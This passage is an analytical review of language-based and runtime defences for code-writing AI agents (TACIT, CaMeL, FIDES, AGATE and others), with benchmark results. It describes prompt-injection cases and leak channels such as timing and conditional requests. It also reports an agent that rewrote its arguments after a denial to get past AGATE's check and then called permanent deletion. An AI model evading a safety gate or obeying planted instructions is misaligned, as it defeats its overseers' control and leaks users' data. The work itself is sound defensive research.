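A later program can calculate the summary's length with `summary.map(_.length)`. The length is classified as well, so again only the user can read it.

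During the researchers' tests, an agent tried to print an access key. The compiler rejected its program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```scala
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val hidden = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
  hidden.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

The program is allowed to read the key. The mistake is calling `println` in the function passed to `map`. In TACIT, `println` requires an output capability, so this function has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`, where `x$1` is the compiler's name for that capability. But `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, so the compiler reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", and no part of the program runs. The agent reads the error and can try something else. The compiler also rejected a similar program in which an agent tried to write classified text to an ordinary file inside `map`.

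### Safe mode and the trusted parts

Casts and reflection in ordinary Scala could make the compiler lose track of a capability. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids both, along with other ways of switching off the checks. Safe mode also restricts global objects and functions to those that are themselves safe. For example, the agent's code can't call Scala's usual `println`, and TACIT's library supplies a version that requires a capability.

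Safe mode can't forbid errors, since any program might divide by zero or run out of memory. But a function inside `map` could fail deliberately and put the secret in its error message. The runtime therefore catches errors and turns them into ordinary values, which it can keep in the container.

Odersky and colleagues assume that the model writing the programs may be working for an attacker, and that any file or web page may contain planted instructions. They trust the compiler, the capability library, the runtime and the model behind `chat`. A fault in any of these could break the guarantee. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but not yet for safe mode.

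The library needs the most care because its developers can mark code as safe, and the compiler then accepts that code without checking it. For example, `chat` has the signature of a pure function, but it sends private text to another model. Calling it is safe only if that model keeps no record that could influence later answers and its operator is allowed to see the text, and the designer has to ensure both.

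### Leaks with and without the container

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of passwords, access keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 legitimate tasks with ten prompt injections, for 120 trials per model. Some injections included the claim that the secrets were only test data, and others included ready-made code for reading them. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority. Each model attempted every trial twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with them as ordinary text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

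| | Leaks with containers | Leaks without | Legitimate tasks completed with containers | Completed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | | |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 | | |

The injections are weak evidence that the containers work, since only three of 240 succeeded without containers. The malicious requests are a better test, because ten of 22 caused leaks without containers and none did with them. But the main reason to expect no leaks is the design of the type system, and the 262 trials mostly check that the software implements it properly.

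The containers did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but this does not mean they made Sonnet more capable. The researchers suggest that without the containers, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and compared it with published results for CaMeL, which labels data while a program runs. In 1,926 attack trials, each system allowed one success. TACIT's counted only because the agent quoted reviews to the user in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel. The agent still booked the right one. The paper gives no results for an undefended agent, so we can't tell how many of the attacks would have worked without a defense.

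The shares of user tasks completed were:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.9% | 52.8% | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| Office work | 50.5% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 40.0% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 64.3% | 1.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

The paper calls these results comparable. That is fair for some of the pairs, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT was 28.5 points behind on office work and 21 points behind on Slack.

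These tests also seem to have relaxed the rule about pure functions. The published signature of the banking function `sendMoney` requires no capability, so the compiler would apparently allow the function inside `map`. The agent is told that side effects inside `map` happen immediately and that it should put them exactly where it wants them. Relaxing the rule may have been hard to avoid, because a program that pays a bill has to read the amount from a file, which arrives as a `Classified[String]`, and pass it to `sendMoney`, which accepts only ordinary values. If the rule was relaxed, the protection came mostly from keeping the agent from reading the wrapped text and the instructions planted in it. In that case, the AgentDojo results are weak evidence for the purity check.

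### The effect on ordinary tasks

Odersky and colleagues tested whether writing Scala makes agents less capable by comparing TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks that involve no attacks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In SWE-bench Lite, the agent must repair faults in real software.

| | Model | Tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
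| | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Shop | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Software repair | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The customer-service scores are averages over ten runs of each task. The researchers attribute the small gains to typed results and the compiler's error messages. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 0.3% to 7.9% of programs failed to compile and needed another attempt, usually just one. Compiling took less than a second.

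This is good evidence that models can write Scala, even with little training data for the new features, but weaker evidence that they can work with tracked capabilities. The airline and shop functions have signatures that mention no capability, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, so agents could mostly write ordinary Scala. The software repairs did use file-system capabilities, and there TACIT scored five tasks lower out of 300. The other agents also made single calls instead of writing programs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing programs from that of the safety rules. Comparing TACIT with programs in ordinary Scala or Python would isolate any loss in performance from the safety rules.

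### What the compiler can't reject

Every program that ran in the customer-service tests had passed the compiler, but the agents failed 22% to 55% of the tasks. The researchers' types prevent unauthorised actions and leaks, but not mistakes. `cancelReservation` accepts any reservation number as text, so a program can cancel the wrong customer's flight without breaking a rule. A designer could prevent that by supplying objects only for the current customer's bookings, each with its own `cancel` method, though the agent could still cancel the wrong flight for that customer.

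The guarantee also covers only Scala code. TACIT lets programs run other software from an approved list, and one example in its documentation runs a Python script. Such a script has all the ambient authority of the account it runs under and may be able to read the protected files directly. The paper advises approving only specific safe commands and also using a sandbox. It lists `sbt` as an example of a safe command, but `sbt` runs code from a project's build files, which an agent may be able to edit.

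Secrets can also leak through timing. A function inside `map` could take longer if the first letter of a password is A, and the agent could measure the delay. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from their claims. `Classified` also doesn't protect files that nobody has marked as classified.

### Adoption cost and expressiveness

The approach requires a tailored interface for each kind of agent, but Odersky and colleagues argue that most of the work is reusable. The shared library has about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and shop interfaces have a few hundred lines each, about as many as the JSON descriptions they replace. Agents can help write new interfaces from existing tool descriptions, and people can review the interfaces before use.

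Line counts probably understate the work, because the designer also has to decide which data is secret and which functions count as pure. The AgentDojo version shows how much depends on those decisions.

CaMeL restricts agents to a subset of Python in which programs can't define their own functions, whereas TACIT allows nearly all of Scala, including recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments.

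The tighter restriction is on what a program can do with a secret. Suppose a user asks the office agent to email the company's lawyer if a contract expires this month. `contract.map(expiresSoon)` returns a `Classified[Boolean]`, but an `if` statement needs an ordinary true or false. The program can't send the email inside `map` either, because sending isn't pure. The compiler rejects both approaches, which prevents a leak, since anyone who sees whether the email went out learns something about the contract. If the designer considers this leak acceptable, the library can include a trusted function that checks the date and sends a fixed message. Every such exception takes work and adds to the code that the designer has to get right.

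### Single-use and state-dependent types

None of these types would stop the loop that floods the greenhouse bed, but a single-use type could. Suppose `open_valve` also required a `WaterPermit`, and the language allowed a program to use each permit only once:

```
open_valve   Bed, WaterPermit → Bool
```

The compiler would reject a loop that passed the same permit to `open_valve` on every iteration. Rust, a widely used language, already enforces this kind of rule. The designer could issue two 90-second permits a day, or ten when a grower needs to soak the soil, so `open_valve` would stay as useful as before.

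A state-dependent type describes the condition a thing is in, and so can control the order of calls:

```
water            DryBed   → MoistBed
add_fertiliser   MoistBed → FedBed
```

A program can't fertilise a dry bed, because `add_fertiliser` doesn't accept a `DryBed`. No function turns a `FedBed` back into a `MoistBed`, so the program could give a second dose only by reusing the old `MoistBed` value. State-dependent types therefore work best when each value can be used just once.

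State-dependent types could enforce rules in Odersky and colleagues' shop interface. The documentation allows an agent to change the items in a pending order only once, but the function accepts any order number any number of times. With these types, looking up an order would return either a `PendingOrder` or a `DeliveredOrder`, and changing the items would use up the `PendingOrder`.

These types still depend on the code that creates their values. If a program can look up the same order again and get a new `PendingOrder`, it can change the items twice. A `PendingOrder` can also become outdated if the warehouse ships the order between the lookup and the change. The compiler can't detect either problem, so the shop's server still has to check the order when the call arrives.

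## Checking compositions while the program runs

The office agent is allowed to read private files and publish text. If the software checks each call separately, a program that reads a confidential memo and then posts it will pass. To stop the leak, the software has to keep some information from the earlier call and use it when checking the later one.

Flaws that appear only when several tools run together seem common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities were of this kind, though the testing software was designed to find such flaws. A compiler can reject some harmful combinations before the program runs, but only a check during the run can use facts such as the address an email is about to be sent to.

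### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and others presented in 2025, runs the agent's program in a special interpreter that tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a task in which the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. A planning model that sees only this request writes a program. In simplified form:

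```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", email, EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Tomorrow",
           body="A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

The planning model never reads the email, so instructions hidden in the email can't add a call to the program. A second, quarantined model reads the email to find the address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. Willison proposed this division in 2023, but it doesn't stop a malicious email from getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The program would then send the message there.

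CaMeL closes the gap with labels. Each value's label records its sources and its permitted readers, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but holding one doesn't give a program the right to do anything. For this task, the labels would look roughly like this:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | the mailbox, and so whoever wrote the email | its sender and recipients |
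| `address` | the quarantined model and `email` | the same people |
| subject and body | the user's request | anyone |

Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy here requires a trusted recipient, and `address` came from an email, so the call passes only if the user already trusts that address. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it. A policy can also check whether the recipient is allowed to read the data being sent. If the program had copied a line of the email into the reminder, Bob would have to be allowed to read that line.

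The address gets the same label whether it is Bob's or an attacker's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, likewise treats the recipient as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email. A legitimate task can therefore trigger the check too.

### CaMeL's results and cost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used to test TACIT. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) list CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, which they could not fully reproduce. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a new run with an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, but without attacks.

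| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, filter on tool results | 0% | 74.1% |
| CaMeL in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL | not tested | 49 of 97 |

The filter is a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. Like CaMeL, it stopped every attack, and more tasks succeeded with it than with CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Zero successful attacks is therefore poor evidence that CaMeL is safer than the filter. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

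In the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL's policies blocked between 17 and 26 of the 97 tasks. Nobody was attacking the agent, so these were all false alarms. Another 22 tasks failed because the program didn't do what the user had asked.

Planning without seeing any data lowers task success even when no policy can block a call. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) switched all policies off and compared five models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add full descriptions of return values to every tool.

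Plans also get long when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL on 17 computer-use tasks. The planning model wrote 313,000 of the 456,000 output tokens because its plans had to cover every screen that might appear.

### Several agents, and the order of calls

CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked a group of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

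Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by giving each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it passes between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the benchmark can't show whether the channels help the strongest models.

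CaMeL's policies also check only the next call, so rules about order are hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues' method turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps before any tool runs. Software called a model checker then searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that fertilises a bed before watering it. If it finds one, the planning model receives the path and tries to repair the program.

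In a simulated security office, this method caught all seven programs that broke rules, for example by cutting a computer off from the network without approval, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result doesn't show how often such rules matter. The method treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject a safe program.

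### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the model still chooses each call after seeing earlier results. FIDES labels data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. Odersky and colleagues point out that such labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation. Anything the model writes afterwards could depend on that value, so FIDES labels the conversation too. After an untrusted email enters the conversation, FIDES can block consequential actions such as emailing an outside address.

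FIDES avoids this for as long as possible. When a result would change the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A quarantined model can extract facts from the variable in a fixed format. The designer can accept some formats as safe, since a yes or no carries much less of an attacker's text than a paragraph.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With policies off, it completed 6.3% fewer. On the 17 computer tasks, FIDES cost $76.07 and CaMeL cost $5.40, probably because the model in FIDES processes a growing conversation again at each step.

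### One policy for a whole session

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, give every tool a policy and combine the policies of all the tools in a session. For tools 1 to n, the main rules are:

```
C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)    sensitivity of the data
P = max(P₁, …, Pₙ)    1 if data must stay inside, else 0
Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ       network zones the session may use
T = min(T₁, …, Tₙ)    hours the session may last
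```

Sensitivity can be public, internal, confidential or restricted. Each rule in the combined policy takes the strictest value among the tools, so adding a tool can tighten the policy but never loosen it. The system has to check all the tools together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

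The system runs its first check before any tool runs. In the default mode, every tool must have the same sensitivity level. A looser mode accepts mixed levels, but both modes reject a session that combines confidential data with a tool that sends data out. During the session, the system records the highest level of data the agent has opened and whether any of it must stay inside. If the agent has opened data that must stay inside and calls a tool that sends data out, the system ends the session.

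Schneider and colleagues applied the first check to every combination of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools:

| | Default mode | Looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs blocked | 95 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
| Groups of three blocked | 535 of 560 | 339 of 560 |

They report no attack tests and no false-alarm rate, but their list of tools suggests false alarms would be frequent. Twenty-two of the tools are modelled on those of a real coding agent. In the default mode, this agent couldn't read a file and update its to-do list in the same session, because files are confidential and the list is only internal. It couldn't read a file and search the web in either mode. The email tool conflicts with every other policy.

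The researchers argue that a person can fix a policy that blocks too much but can't undo a leak. That is true, but a company whose agents can't do ordinary work will probably relax the policies or switch the system off.

The evidence for checking during a session is three worked scenarios. In one, an agent looks up confidential salary data and then tries to upload something to the cloud, and the system ends the session. Under the published policies, the first check would have rejected that combination of tools before the session began, so the scenario doesn't show what checking during the session adds.

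### AGATE

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, describe a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a record that outsiders can read. The value is really an access key. Their system, AGATE, connects to existing agent software without changing its code and keeps these records:

| Record | Contents | When AGATE intervenes |
|---|---|---|
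| Permissions | the operator's standing rules, and approvals for particular calls | nothing in the record covers the call |
| Sources | file paths, and fingerprints of 12-character pieces of text the agent has read | matching text is about to go somewhere the policy forbids |
| Effects | requests to act on each target | the agent repeats a request that crosses a protected boundary |

The decision does not involve a language model. A statement in a document that the user has approved a refund has no effect, because AGATE accepts approvals only from the operator or from the software that asks the user. If a call needs approval and nobody is available, AGATE denies the call and keeps it for review.

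In tests on 12 simulated business tasks, including refunds and email deletion, AGATE issued between 19 and 28 denials, depending on which tools the operator had permitted beforehand. These counts don't show how many attacks it prevented. In an earlier run, AGATE denied a call while an agent was cleaning up a mailbox. The agent rewrote the arguments so that the text no longer matched, then called the simulated permanent-deletion function. CaMeL's labels survive rewriting inside a program because its interpreter tracks each value instead of comparing text.

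Another comparison is between a platform where AGATE could only record and one where it could block. The expected business call occurred in all 12 tasks on the first platform and in two of the 12 on the second. This difference looks more favourable to AGATE but doesn't measure its effect, because the platforms also differed in other ways, including the instructions that reached the agent.

AGATE denied eight calls across six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five denials came from legitimate reuse of text, two from files with matching names, and one from a correct application of the rules. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these tasks failed as a result.

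### Approval inside a program

When a policy can't settle a case, the system has to ask a person. The designer of a code-writing agent has to decide when to ask:

| Design | What the person sees | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole program | the code, before anything happens | the variables have no values yet, and one line may run 10,000 times |
| Pause at marked calls | the actual arguments of one call | earlier calls have already taken effect, and data may go out of date during the wait |
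| Keep some tools out of programs | an ordinary single call | programs can't combine these tools with others or use them in loops |

Cloudflare's *Codemode* documentation describes the last design. The software leaves tools marked as needing approval out of the programming interface, and developers have to offer them as ordinary tool calls. According to the documentation, approval within programs "is not supported yet". A program can call any unmarked tool without approval, including a payment function that a developer forgot to mark. With Anthropic's implementation, developers can add their own approval step at the pause before each tool call.

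An approval should cover only what the person saw. AGATE ties each approval to the exact arguments, so changing the recipient of an email requires a new one. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A program could use one approval to make the same payment three times, which is one reason AGATE also checks for repeated requests.

The program also has to handle a refusal. If a person rejects the fourth of ten changes, the first three have already been made, and the model needs a record of them.

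Willison and Costa et al. both warn about approval fatigue, in which people who get constant requests start to approve everything. If each of CaMeL's false alarms with Claude Haiku 4.5 had become a question, the user would have answered one roughly every four to six tasks. Asking once about a batch of 2,000 updates reduces the number of questions, but the user may miss a single wrong update.

### Dry runs, reversible actions and quotas

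A dry run lets a person approve a program's effects instead of its code. The runtime executes the program with real data but records each action instead of performing it. The person then sees, for example, that the program would send 2,000 emails, three of them outside the company.

A dry run can differ from the real one. If the program checks whether `open_valve` succeeded, the runtime has to return a made-up result, and the program may take a different branch when the valve really opens. The data may also change before the real run. Even functions that seem only to read can do harm during a dry run. For example, `open_page` would still send a private address to an outside server.

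Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to the bin or schedule a payment for the next day. Similarly, AGATE stores proposed changes to an agent's long-term memory files as drafts until the operator accepts them, although a shell command may bypass this. Combining actions can remove the protection. For example, a program can move a file to the bin and then empty the bin, after which the file can't be recovered.

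Quotas stop harmful repetition that labels can miss. The loop that floods the greenhouse bed may use only trusted values, so checking where they came from would not block any of its calls. A limit of 180 seconds of water per bed per day would block the third 90-second watering. The total has to be stored outside the program and carried over from one program to the next, or the agent could reset it by running a new program.

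AGATE can limit how often an agent uses a permission, how much it spends per call and how much it spends in total. If AGATE can't read the amount in a call, a permission with a spending limit doesn't cover that call. AGATE deducts the amount before the call goes out, so a payment that fails still uses up part of the allowance. Each permission has its own limit, so ten permissions for £400 each allow £4,000 in total unless the designer adds an overall limit.

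Time limits help too. Cloudflare stops a program after 30 seconds by default, which would end the infinite loop that checks Slack. But a program can send many emails in 30 seconds.

### Labels that spread and effects that escape

If a program summarises nine public files and one private file, the whole summary counts as private, and so does anything the program computes from it. In Schneider and colleagues' system, opening one restricted file labels the rest of the session as restricted. Someone eventually has to remove a label so that useful work can continue, and every removal could leak private data.

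A program can also reveal a value without passing it to a function:

```python
if "merger" in memo:
    open_page("https://example.com/a")
else:
    open_page("https://example.com/b")
```

Neither address contains any text from the memo, but the choice of address reveals to the server whether the memo mentions a merger. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's developers studied leaks through conditional requests like these, through errors that change what the program does next, and through timing. Their interpreter doesn't give programs a clock, and its strict mode labels whatever depends on a private condition, which would let a policy block both requests. The same policy could block the email to the company's lawyer about an expiring contract.

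An attacker can't add a branch to a CaMeL program, because the planning model writes the program from the trusted request. But data the attacker controls may determine which existing branch runs. If the user asked the agent to pay or reject an invoice depending on what a document says, whoever wrote the document can influence the choice.

Some effects happen after the check has finished. On one platform, a change occurred about 25 seconds after a tool finished, and AGATE's records contained no matching effect. A permitted call can also start another program or schedule a job whose later actions never pass through the gate. A single call can create an email forwarding rule that sends out every message that arrives, so a designer should treat permission to create the rule as permission to send all of those messages.
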